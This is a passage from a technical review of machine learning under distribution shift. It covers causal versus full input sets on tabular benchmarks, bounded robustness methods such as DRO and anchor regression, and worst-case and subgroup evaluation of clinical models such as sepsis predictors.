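- Arguably causal: all the causal inputs, plus those that may affect the target, including ones that the target may affect in return.
- Anti-causal: the target almost certainly affects the input, and not the other way round.

The diabetes task uses racial groups as its environments. Education, sex, marital status and former smoking count as causal inputs. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The table shows how many inputs fall into each category in five of the tasks.

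| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for the main comparison, from boosted decision trees to neural networks, and chose their settings using only data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, the models that used all the inputs had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments, within the margin of error. Models that used only the arguably causal inputs came next, and those that used only the causal inputs came last.

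Using only causal inputs did not reduce the loss of accuracy between environments either. In seven tasks, the loss was significantly smaller with all the inputs. The causal inputs had a smaller loss only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In all five tasks that had anti-causal inputs, which a cautious developer might drop first, adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy in new environments.

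In the eight tasks with enough data from several environments, IRM and four related specialised methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal inputs. This is consistent with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison on images. Causal discovery algorithms rarely found any causes. For example, the invariance test by Peters and colleagues found any in only one of six tasks.

Nastl and Hardt also used another 460,000 models to check whether mistakes in sorting the inputs could explain the results. They moved single inputs in and out of the groups and tried 500 random subsets for each task. The only subsets that clearly beat the full set were for predicting whether students answer a question correctly. All of them left out the skill that the question tested, which is one of the study's clearest examples of a cause.

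Part of the gap arises because the strict selection keeps so little information. Five inputs out of 7,491 will rarely predict a death in hospital well, and in seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the majority outcome. The arguably causal set provides a fairer comparison. In 15 tasks, its loss of accuracy between environments was indistinguishable from that of the full set, so it offered no extra stability to make up for its lower accuracy.

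### Stable inputs and causal inputs are different sets

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theorems, but they argue that data like these are unlikely to meet the assumptions, and that advocates of causal methods should now produce real benchmarks where the methods succeed. The replies mostly concern which assumptions failed.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the plots in Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each input's relation to the target changed between environments. In three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models, this relation had changed most for many of the inputs labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, and had hardly changed for many non-causal inputs. They conclude that the labels were wrong or that unrecorded variables confounded the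 relations. Either way, the full models had stable inputs that the causal models lacked.

The graphical test would predict this, because the records rarely contain all of a target's direct causes. If people born in a certain country earn less in one state because few of them there speak English, the link between birthplace and income will vary from state to state, even if birthplace is a cause of income. Effects of the target can also be stable, as some symptoms are. The developer should therefore ask which mechanisms change, and cannot answer that just by knowing whether an input comes before or after the target.

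Machlanski and colleagues also simulated the equation

y = ax + s bᵀr + noise

where x is the causal input, r stands for the other inputs and s = 1 in training. With s still 1 in testing, the model with all the inputs did better. When they changed s to −1, the model with only x did better. The simulation confirms that a large enough reversal favours the smaller model, which Nastl and Hardt had also found in simulations of their own. It says nothing about how often such reversals happen.

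A second group of replies questions the benchmarks. On many of them, models that are more accurate in the training environment are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that such benchmarks lack the shifts they are meant to test, because a harmful shift should make models that rely on unstable relations do worse.

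Averaging over a benchmark can also hide such shifts. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of test examples on which the pattern reverses. It found coherent groups, sometimes more than half of the test set, where models that were more accurate on the training distribution were less accurate after the shift. A search for reversals will nearly always find some, so the size of these groups is more convincing than their existence.

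Methods built for stability should do better than others in bad environments, so average accuracy is a poor measure of their advantage. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that its method was only competitive with others on average but had the highest accuracy in the worst environment.

These replies explain Nastl and Hardt's results but don't overturn them. If ordinary benchmarks contain few harmful shifts, many ordinary deployments may too. But Nastl and Hardt name two tasks where causal methods may be useful, including predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, the setting of the asthma rule.

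### Which shifts occur in tables of data

If only P(X) changes, a flexible model with plenty of data should keep all its inputs because, as Nastl and Hardt point out, the best prediction for each x is the same in every environment. The case for stability therefore depends on changes in P(Y|X).

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how common such changes are in five datasets from the US census and traffic records. They trained models in one place or period, tested them in another, and split each loss of accuracy into a part due to P(X) and a part due to P(Y|X). Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of environments, and in 87% of those pairs the change in P(Y|X) accounted for more than half of the loss.

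Liu and colleagues also examined five popular benchmarks that compare demographic groups. They found that a model trained on the largest group was nearly as good for the smallest group as a model trained on the smallest group itself. One of the five benchmarks uses the same health survey as Nastl and Hardt's diabetes task, so that task may involve little conditional shift, although Liu and colleagues split the survey by both sex and race.

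Accuracy on the line also depends on the kind of shift. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods with 200 settings each. When they created a shift in age alone, accuracy in the source population explained 84% of the variation in accuracy in the target population. When income models moved from California to Puerto Rico, where changes in P(Y|X) caused 89% of the drop in performance, source accuracy explained only 19%. In that case, source accuracy gives a developer little help in choosing a model for the target population.

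These findings may support stable prediction less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues suspect that most conditional shifts in tables come from missing variables, and selecting among the recorded inputs cannot fix that. Adding a missing variable can help. In one of their examples, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 was 81.7% accurate in California and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. After the researchers added a census variable for how well the person speaks English, accuracy was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico. The gap shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1 without any special training method.

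### Guarding against shifts of limited size

A stable predictor protects against shifts of any size, including sizes that will never occur. Bounded methods assume a limit. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model f to minimise

max E_Q[loss of f], over all distributions Q within distance r of the training distribution

The radius r determines how much protection the developer gets. Versions of DRO measure distance differently. The χ² version measures it as the average squared difference between 1 and the importance weights that turn the training distribution into Q.

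In the earlier clinic with more older patients, the weights were 0.375 for 80% of the training patients and 3.5 for the other 20%, so the distance is 0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² ≈ 1.56. A radius of 1.56 would cover that clinic. It would also cover a population made up entirely of the 39% of training patients with the largest errors, because their weights would be 1/0.39 and everyone else's zero. The radius doesn't limit the shift to age, so DRO gives up accuracy to guard against many populations that will never occur at any clinic. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, DRO methods' performance varied a lot with their settings.

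Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses information about the direction of the shift. It takes data from several environments and splits each prediction error into the average error in that environment and the deviation from that average. It then minimises

E[deviation²] + γ E[environment average²]

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression on the pooled data. A larger γ penalises errors that differ systematically between environments. For linear models, the fitted model has the lowest worst-case error over mean shifts up to √γ times as large as those in the training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that if the shifts can be arbitrarily large, the solution becomes a stable predictor.

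The blood-marker example shows what lies between the two extremes. Let the model apply only a fraction w of the correction that the marker suggests. The marker accounts for 3 of the stable model's 4 units of squared error, so the error becomes

1 + 3(1 − w)² + w²d²

The error is the ordinary model's 1 + d² when w = 1 and the stable model's 4 when w = 0. If d can be anywhere between −r and r, the worst-case error is lowest at w = 3/(3 + r²). Anchor regression gives the same w with γ = r² if the training hospitals' shifts have a standard deviation of 1.

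| Model | Fraction w | Error at d = 0 | Error at d = 2 | Error at d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| Radius 1 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 10.2 |
| Radius 2 | 0.43 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Radius 4 | 0.16 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Stable | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The model with radius 2 has a lower error than the stable one for all shifts up to 3.3, well beyond its own radius. Replacing r with s in the formula for w gives the value that minimises the average error. At s = 1.73, where the ordinary and stable models both have an average error of 4, using half the correction reduces it to 2.5. A developer who can put a reasonable limit on the shift therefore rarely has to settle for either the ordinary or the stable model.

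Cross-validation within the training hospital can't be used to choose the radius, because error at d = 0 rises with the radius and the ordinary model always has the lowest error. A better basis is how much the mechanism has differed between past environments. If five laboratories' readings of the marker have differed from the training laboratory's by 0.4 to 1.8 points, a radius of 2 covers all five with a small margin. A developer with data from several hospitals can also leave out each hospital in turn, train on the others with several radii, and compare the errors on the hospital left out.

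Neither approach helps with a kind of change that has never happened before. In their work on graph surgery, Subbaswamy and colleagues object that bounded methods guarantee nothing for shifts larger than the chosen limit, and they prefer protection against shifts of any size where failures are dangerous. Their argument is convincing for treatment policies, which a hospital can reverse overnight, but weaker for laboratory readings, because technicians would notice and recalibrate a machine that was far off.

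### Agents that adapt to many shifts

All the predictors so far are fixed before deployment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that learns what has changed and then chooses a new policy. Its regret is the difference between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. They prove that if an agent has zero regret under a large enough set of shifts, its policies are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its reward. If its regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate and gets more accurate as regret falls.

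The proof works by gradually changing one mechanism and recording when the agent switches decisions. For example, suppose an umbrella is worth carrying only if the chance of rain is above 30%. If someone artificially adds rain on a growing share of days, the share at which a perfect agent starts carrying an umbrella shows how often it rains without interference. Repeating this for different variables and shifts shows how the variables affect one another.

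The theorem needs strong assumptions. The shifts must include every mixture of interventions on single variables, and the agent must be told which shift it faces. The agent's decision may affect the reward directly but not through the other variables. The best decision must depend on the environment, since otherwise one policy would be enough everywhere. The result holds for all causal models except rare ones where probabilities cancel out exactly.

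The theorem is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's results. They tested models on one or a few shifts per task, many of them probably mild, and a model can do well on those without any causal knowledge. The theorem also doesn't imply that a model should use only the direct causes as inputs. An agent with a complete causal model would use symptoms, prescriptions and anything else informative in the environment it faces.

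### Choosing a model

With a few labelled cases from the target environment, the developer can compare candidate input sets directly. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this for linear regression. The developer has many source records, a few labelled target records and, from partial causal knowledge, a list of input sets that may be stable. In the paper's skin cancer example, the developer knows that the two causes are safe to use and that skin tone affects one symptom, but does not know whether a second symptom has shifted. The candidates are therefore the causes alone and the causes with the second symptom.

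The target records can reliably identify the best candidate only if its target error is lower than the others' by a margin at least of the order of log(number of candidates) / (number of target records). Below that, no algorithm can reliably pick the better candidate, even with unlimited source data. In the blood-marker example, the margin between the ordinary and stable models is 13 at d = 4 but only 1 at d = 2, so choosing between them at d = 2 requires about 13 times as many labelled patients.

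If the margin is large enough and the source data are good, learning can take far fewer target records. The number needed is proportional to the number of inputs divided by the acceptable excess error when learning from target data alone, but only to the number of inputs when the method starts with a good list of candidates. The method must select among them carefully, because simple cross-validation can need a much larger margin, of the order of 1/√(number of target records).

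These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Look for a missing variable. If recording it would make the relation stable, as English ability nearly did in Puerto Rico, there may be little left to trade.
2. Estimate the plausible size of each remaining shift from past environments, and ask whether anything limits it.
3. Calculate the break-even shift by comparing the ordinary and stable models in simulated environments, as in the stepwise rule.
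4. Set the largest error that would be acceptable in a single environment. If that is 10 in the blood-marker example, the ordinary model is acceptable for shifts up to 3 and the model with radius 2 for shifts up to 6.6.
5. If plausible shifts are well below break-even and errors matter mainly on average, keep all the inputs. If the shifts are larger but limited, use a bounded method. If nothing limits them and one bad environment would be very costly, use the stable predictor.
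6. If labelled target data are available, test all these candidates on them, and let the data overrule step 5 when the gap between candidates is large enough to detect.

When the model itself will cause the shift, there is less choice about how much accuracy to give up for stability. The pneumonia triage tool was certain to change the admission policy, so it would have made no sense to average over milder shifts. The first labelled target data would have been the outcomes of asthmatics sent home.

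## Estimate worst-case performance before deployment from one dataset

Labelled data from a new hospital may not exist until doctors there have used the model on patients. A reviewer can ask for tests on data from several other hospitals first, but collecting such data is expensive, and those hospitals may not differ in the ways that matter. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) use a single test dataset to estimate how badly a finished model could perform. They intend the method for outside reviewers such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which funded the work.

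### The worst subsample

The reviewer makes three choices:

- Z, the variables whose distribution stays fixed, such as age and whether the patient has the disease.
- W, the variables whose distribution may change given Z, such as whether a doctor ordered a blood test.
- 1 − α, the size of the subsample to look for, as a proportion of the dataset.

If V is the remaining variables, the joint distribution is P(V | W, Z) P(W | Z) P(Z), and only P(W | Z) may change. The method finds the fraction 1 − α of the data on which the model has the highest average loss, taking the same proportion of patients at every value of Z so that the distribution of Z stays the same. If Z is empty and W contains all the model's inputs, the result is a worst-case covariate shift.

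The method must select patients only by W and Z, not by whether the model was wrong about them. Otherwise the result would be of little use for judging the model. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) points out that any classifier with 80% accuracy has a 100% error rate on some fifth of its test data.

In an invented dataset, half the patients are old and half are young. Doctors test 25% of the old and 10% of the young, and the model makes more errors on tested patients.

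| Patients | Share of dataset | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old, tested | 12.5% | 0.40 |
| Old, not tested | 37.5% | 0.10 |
| Young, tested | 5% | 0.30 |
| Young, not tested | 45% | 0.05 |

The average error is 0.125. Suppose that only testing practice may change and 1 − α = 0.5. The worst subsample contains half of the old patients and half of the young, including all the tested patients in each group. Half of its old patients are tested, so their error is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25. A fifth of its young patients are tested, so their error is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. The worst-case error is the average of the two, 0.175.

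If age may change as well, the method can take any half of the dataset. It takes all the tested patients and fills the remaining places with untested old patients. The error is now 0.195, and 90% of the subsample is old. A reviewer interested in testing practice would mostly learn that the model does worse on old people. Subbaswamy and colleagues saw this with a real diagnostic model at 1 − α = 0.6. The ages in the worst subsample differed a lot from those in the full dataset when all the inputs could shift, but not when only test orders could.

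The testing rate doubled in both age groups because a subsample of half the patients can at most double the share with any given feature. In general, the method covers every new P(W | Z) that makes no value of W more than 1/(1 − α) times as likely as before. Distributionally robust training uses similar sets of distributions, but here the model is fixed and the reviewer only measures its loss.

### Estimating the worst case

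With four groups of patients, the worst subsample is easy to find by hand. Real datasets have continuous variables and too many combinations to list, so Subbaswamy and colleagues use an equivalent formula for the worst-case risk R, the dual of the original problem:

R = E[(μ(W, Z) − η(Z))₊ / (1 − α) + η(Z)]

Here μ(W, Z) is the model's average loss on patients with those values of W and Z. The threshold η(Z) separates the worst 1 − α of patients with a given Z, ranked by μ, from the rest. The subscript + means negative values count as zero. Among the old patients in the example, η is 0.10, because at least half of them have an average error no higher than that. Only the 25% who are tested exceed it, by 0.30 each, so the formula gives 0.25 × 0.30 / 0.5 + 0.10 = 0.25, as before.

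A reviewer can estimate μ and η with any flexible machine-learning method, but there are two risks. One is that if the same patients are used to fit μ and calculate R, the fitted μ may follow chance errors and make an ordinary group look dangerous. Cross-fitting avoids this by dividing the dataset into, say, ten parts and, for each part, using estimates of μ and η fitted on the other nine.

The other risk is that flexible methods tend to smooth out extremes. If the fitted μ for tested old patients is 0.34 instead of 0.40, the formula gives 0.16 instead of 0.175. The debiasing term corrects this using the recorded losses. It adds up the actual loss minus the fitted μ for every patient in the worst subsample, then divides the total by the number of patients in the full dataset and by 1 − α. Tested old patients make up 12.5% of the dataset and their losses are 0.06 higher than predicted, so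 the correction is 0.125 × 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.015, which restores 0.175.

Because of this correction, small errors in μ and η largely cancel out. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks like 1/√N for N patients, as it would for an ordinary average, even if the estimates of μ and η improve more slowly. The reviewer can also calculate a confidence interval. These guarantees require the estimates of μ and η to converge to the true values somewhat faster than N^(−1/3).

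The estimate is less reliable for small subsamples. Its variance increases as 1 − α shrinks, and a smoothed μ can miss a rare group with very high losses. The correction can't fix that error, so the estimate understates the worst-case loss. When W has only a few values, such as tested and untested, many patients tie at the threshold. The method breaks ties by adding a tiny random number to each fitted μ, which changes the estimate by no more than the largest number added.

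### The sepsis models and a second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to models that diagnose sepsis from emergency department records. The data covered 278,947 encounters at Hospital A over four years, 2.1% of which involved sepsis. The researchers held out 10,000 encounters for evaluation and trained two random forests on the rest, an ordinary model and one that used graph surgery to be stable under changes in test ordering. W represented which laboratory tests staff had ordered, and Z represented age, sex and whether the patient had sepsis. The loss was 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, so accuracy is 1 minus the average loss.

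The researchers checked the estimates on 96,574 encounters from Hospital B, in the same network as Hospital A. Patients' ages were similar at the two hospitals, but staff at B ordered a lactate test for 23% of patients, against 11% at A. As the worst subsamples for the ordinary model got smaller, the share of tested patients rose, reaching 23% at 1 − α = 0.39. The researchers therefore expected accuracy at B to be no worse than the estimate for 0.39. Actual accuracy at B was lower than at A and about equal to that estimate, well inside the 95% confidence interval.

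This is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of hospitals in one network. The worst case is a lower limit on accuracy, and most hospitals with the same testing rate should do better, so the close match may be partly a coincidence. Evidence that accuracy stays above this limit at many hospitals would be more convincing.

Matching the overall testing rate also doesn't guarantee that the shifts considered include the one to Hospital B. At 1 − α = 0.39, a test can become at most 2.6 times as likely for any kind of patient. If doctors at B tested young patients without sepsis four times as often as doctors at A, the worst-case estimate would not cover Hospital B, even though the overall rate only doubled. The researchers also needed to know B's testing rate to choose 0.39, so a reviewer with no information about future hospitals has to guess the value.

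Accuracy is a poor measure for a disease this rare. A model that predicted no sepsis for everyone would be right 97.9% of the time. It would also appear perfectly stable across subsamples, because Z includes sepsis and the method therefore keeps the frequency of sepsis at 2.1% in each one. At Hospital B, where sepsis was slightly more common (2.8%), the same model's accuracy would drop to 97.2% for reasons unrelated to test ordering. The higher frequency of sepsis may also explain some of the ordinary model's lower accuracy there.

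The study gives three examples of how a reviewer might use the estimates:

- Comparing models. The surgery-trained model increasingly outperformed the ordinary one as the worst subsamples shrank, but the difference was significant only at 1 − α of 0.1 or less. Shifts of that size can make a test up to ten times as likely. A subsample of 1,000 encounters would also contain only about 21 cases of sepsis.
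- Comparing a model with current practice. The ordinary model was more accurate than qSOFA, a simple warning score, on all of its own worst subsamples. The researchers conclude that it is safe relative to the standard of care under many testing patterns. Accuracy doesn't support this, because a score that raises more alarms can catch more sepsis and still be wrong more often.
- Writing a warning. In smaller worst subsamples, the correlation between having sepsis and getting a test was weaker. The model is therefore likely to do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively.

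The warning is the most useful of these because a hospital can use it to decide what to check in its own practice. The method also works with other losses, so a reviewer could repeat the analysis with a missed case of sepsis weighted much more heavily than a false alarm.

### What a single dataset leaves out

Every subsample consists of patients already in the dataset, so the method can make a situation more common but can't evaluate one that never occurred. For example, emergency department records can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, because some intensive care events never happen in an emergency department. A low worst-case risk may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the dataset has little variety.

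A new P(W | Z) may not describe anything a hospital could do. Suppose that doctors in the example test the old patients who look ill, and that nobody recorded how patients looked. The error of 0.40 is then the model's error on old patients who look ill. If a new hospital also tests an equal number of old patients who look well, and the model's error on them is 0.15, the error among old patients will be 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.19. The method gives 0.25 because it assumes that the additional tested patients are like those already tested.

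Subbaswamy and colleagues give conditions under which a shift in P(W | Z) is the same as a policy change, in which doctors follow a new rule for choosing W. Informally, Z must account for any confounding between W and whatever W affects. If the causal graph has no hidden common causes, it is enough for Z to contain every variable that W does not affect, directly or indirectly. They prove a similar result for graphs with two-headed arrows. Z can also include additional variables that come before W in the causal order, but each one leaves fewer similar patients with different values of W. If doctors at the old hospital never tested anyone who looked well, recording appearance would only reveal that the data cannot be used to estimate performance under a policy of testing such patients.

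The sepsis study used a graph in which test orders depend only on age, sex and sepsis. Doctors probably also consider temperature and heart rate when ordering tests, and the records included both. Adding these to Z would make it more plausible that the worst subsamples represent new testing policies. Even without a causal interpretation, the subsamples describe groups of patients on whom the model does badly.

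### Changes the reviewer can name

A proportion like 20% is hard to translate into doctors' behaviour. In an example from Thams and colleagues, half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. If Z is the disease and W is the test, a subsample with a fifth of the healthy patients and a fifth of the sick can include only healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not. At any 1 − α below 0.27, the worst subsample therefore corresponds to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

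They propose that the reviewer specify the change as a formula with a few adjustable numbers. For a test order, the formula could be

log-odds of a test at the new hospital = log-odds at the old hospital + δ₀ for healthy patients, or + δ₁ for sick patients

If δ₀ = δ₁, doctors test everyone more or everyone less. If the two differ, doctors also change which patients they prefer to test. The reviewer sets limits on the δ values, and all the distributions within those limits form a parametric robustness set. The set can include changes to several mechanisms at once, such as an older population and a new testing policy. The mechanisms that change must follow distributions in the exponential family, which is a broad class. This requirement restricts continuous variables but not variables with a few categories. The method assumes nothing about the form of the mechanisms that stay the same.

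Reweighting the data, as in the correction for covariate shift, is one way to estimate the loss under such a change. Suppose the hospital in the first example doubles the odds of a test for everyone. The testing rate rises from 25% to 40% among the old and from 10% to about 18% among the young. Each tested old patient gets the weight 0.40/0.25 = 1.6, and each untested old patient gets 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. With similar weights for the young, the average error rises from 0.125 to 0.158. For comparison, the worst subsample at 1 − α = 0.5 was equivalent to tripling the odds of a test for the old and multiplying them by 2.25 for the young.

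Reweighting becomes unreliable when some weights are very large, and finding the worst values of δ is a hard search problem because the loss can have many separate peaks. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near δ = 0 by a quadratic curve. For the same δ in every group, it is

new loss ≈ old loss + gδ + ½Hδ²

with g = E[cov(loss, W | Z)] and H = E[cov(loss, (W − E[W | Z])² | Z)]. The slope g is positive if, among otherwise similar patients, the tested ones have higher losses, since more testing then raises the average. H describes how this effect speeds up or slows down as testing increases. Both are averages over the existing data, so no weights are needed, and fast algorithms can find the worst point of a quadratic within a limit on the size of δ.

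In the example, g is 0.039 and H is 0.023. Doubling the odds means δ = log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the approximation gives 0.158, which matches the exact answer to three decimal places. If the hospital multiplied the odds by 20, the approximation would give 0.346, but the exact answer is 0.292. The approximation is accurate for modest changes but can be badly wrong for large ones.

### How the reviewer narrows the set

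Thams and colleagues use their example with testing rates of 73% and 27% to show how a reviewer might work with doctors to choose the limits. The model's accuracy is 75% before any shift. With no limits, the worst-case accuracy is 16%, at the hospital that tests only healthy people. Doctors would reject this case as absurd, so the reviewer next limits how differently the change can affect sick and healthy patients. The worst-case accuracy rises to 50%, but now the hospital tests nobody. In the third round, the reviewer allows only changes that affect all patients alike and reduce the testing rate by at most 20 percentage points. The worst-case accuracy is then 69%.

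The same model can therefore have a worst-case accuracy of 16%, 50% or 69%, depending on which shifts its reviewers consider plausible. A developer who wants a good result has a reason to set narrow limits on the shift. Anyone who publishes a worst case should also report the shift that produces it, so that readers can judge whether the limits were reasonable.

Analysts can also use the estimates to find how large a shift must be before a stable model outperforms an ordinary one. In a related simulation, a model that used age alone did better than one that also used test orders and results, but only if testing fell substantially.

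### A test on generated faces

The main experiment in Thams and colleagues tested a classifier that predicts gender from images of faces. A generative model produced the images from gender and eight other attributes, such as baldness and glasses, so the researchers could generate new images after any shift and measure the classifier's true accuracy. They allowed the probability of each attribute to change separately for every combination of its causes, which gave 31 adjustable numbers, and they limited the length of the vector formed by these numbers. They then searched for the worst shift in 100 simulated validation sets, using either the quadratic approximation or the reweighted estimate. The classifier's accuracy without a shift was 91.2%.

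| Average accuracy (%) | Limit 2 | Limit 6 | Limit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift from the quadratic search: true accuracy | 87.4 | 73.6 | 64.8 |
| Same shift: quadratic estimate | 86.3 | 71.1 | 46.6 |
| Same shift: reweighted estimate | 86.3 | 71.5 | 62.5 |
| Shift from the reweighted search: true accuracy | 88.9 | 74.6 | 59.6 |
| Same shift: reweighted estimate | 82.1 | 46.3 | 13.0 |

At the smallest limit, the quadratic search found the more harmful shift in 96% of simulations and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for the reweighted search. One typical shift it found raised the share of older women who are bald from 4.7% to 10.9%, which suggests that the classifier uses baldness to predict that someone is male. Accuracy under this shift was lower than under any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

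The bottom row shows the problem with using reweighting both to find a shift and to measure its effect. Reweighted estimates are noisy, and a search for the lowest one tends to select a shift where noise makes the estimate far too low. At the largest limit, this approach estimated an accuracy of 13.0% when the true accuracy was 59.6%. Finding the shift with the quadratic curve and then measuring its effect by reweighting worked best, with estimates within about 2.3 percentage points of the true accuracy at all the limits tested. However, this combination did not always find the worst shift; at the largest limit, the reweighted search found one with a true accuracy about 5 points lower.

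These results come from artificial images and a known causal graph. With real photographs, a reviewer would need labels for every attribute that might shift. The method also doesn't cover changes that affect the images but not the attributes, such as a new camera. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case estimate will be too optimistic if the chosen shifts leave out important real ones.

### Choosing between the two methods

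Both methods need only the original data and the model's losses on it, so a reviewer can use them without access to the model's code. The worst-subsample method doesn't require the reviewer to supply a formula for the change and can find combinations that nobody thought of, but its worst case may be absurd. The parametric method requires a formula, which excludes absurd cases but also any change that the formula cannot express. Thams and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary.

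A reviewer can reasonably start by looking at what the worst subsamples contain. If the model does well on all of them, including small ones, no named change to the same mechanism within that range can do much harm. If it does badly on some, the reviewer can ask doctors whether any hospital works the way those subsamples suggest, and use their answer to define a narrower set of changes.

### From a bad subsample to groups of patients

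The worst subsample can mix several kinds of patients, so knowing that the model does badly on it is not enough to write a warning. Submissions to the FDA for medical imaging software usually report results by age, sex, race, scanner or type of disease. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* notes that such analyses generally require knowing the important subgroups in advance.

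Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, add a step that describes the worst subsample in words. Their method, AFISP, works as follows:

1. The reviewer lists the features that may define a subgroup and sets a minimum level of performance.
2. The method finds the worst subsamples of different sizes and picks the largest one on which the model falls below the minimum.
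3. A second program learns simple rules that separate patients in this subsample from everyone else, such as "has anaemia and lung disease".
4. The method tests the model on all patients who fit each rule, and keeps the rules with significantly and substantially worse performance.

To test AFISP, the researchers built a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, patterned on one in clinical use. The data covered 60,998 encounters from five hospitals, with 91 features, most of them other illnesses. The model's AUC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 on the worst 5% of encounters. With the minimum AUC set at 0.944, a figure taken from a simpler model, AFISP analysed the worst 10% of encounters and found 13 subgroups.

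| Subgroup | Patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 |
| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 |

Nine of the 13 rules combine at least two features, so a reviewer who checked one feature at a time would have missed them. Adding more patients from the worst subgroup to the training data raised the AUC both within that subgroup and overall. This suggests that the model performed poorly there because it was trained on too few such patients.

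The researchers found the subgroups and calculated these AUCs on the same encounters, which tends to make performance in the selected subgroups look worse than it is. AUC also depends on how much patients differ from one another. Patients who all have respiratory failure are harder to rank by risk than a mix of very sick and fairly healthy people, so a lower AUC doesn't necessarily mean that the predicted risks are less accurate.

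An exhaustive search is more thorough than AFISP. SliceFinder, an earlier program, checked all 34,716 subgroups defined by one or two features and reported 748 with poor performance, many of them overlapping. In a simulation with one faulty subgroup, SliceFinder found it in 94.6% of 50 trials and AFISP in 83.4%. AFISP produces a shorter list, and its running time grows much more slowly with the number of features. A reviewer concerned about safety might prefer the longer list when there are few enough features to make the search feasible. Neither program can find a subgroup that is missing from the data. For example, if a model fails on patients with HIV and the dataset has almost none, neither program will detect the failure.

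### When some data from the new setting exist

Several newer tools also use data from the target environment, so they can't be applied until that data is available, but they can evaluate a specific shift. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests which subgroups lose a lot of performance and whether a shift in inputs or in outcomes is responsible. Like the worst-subsample method, it uses debiased estimates so that its statistical tests are valid. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) estimates the distance between two environments from samples of both and uses it to bound how much performance can change. The usual estimate of this distance is too high, so the paper proposes a corrected one.

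Inputs from the new hospital can be enough to estimate the model's error there, even if that hospital has no outcomes and the old one recorded only some. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study the case where past decisions determined whose outcomes the old hospital recorded. In an invented example, half of the old hospital's patients are older and half are younger, and the model's error is 20% for older patients and 5% for younger ones. The old hospital recorded outcomes for 80% of its older patients and 20% of its younger ones. At the new hospital, 30% of patients are older, so the true error there is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%.

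| Correction | Estimated error |
|---|---|
| None | 17.0% |
| For the new hospital's ages only | 14.5% |
| For missing outcomes only | 12.5% |
| For both | 9.5% |

Ulichney and Coston derive a debiased estimate that makes both corrections for any model and loss. In tests on the eICU database of health records, it was closer to the true error than methods that made only one correction or combined the two more simply. The estimate assumes covariate shift, which can fail if the new hospital also orders tests differently. The reviewer then has to ask again how large a change in policy is plausible.

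## Monitor the deployed model and find the cause of a drop

No dataset collected before 2020 contained patients with COVID-19, so no worst-case estimate based on such data could have covered them. In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, a supplier of health-record software, because it raised too many false alarms. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the false alarms to changes in the patient population during the pandemic that altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

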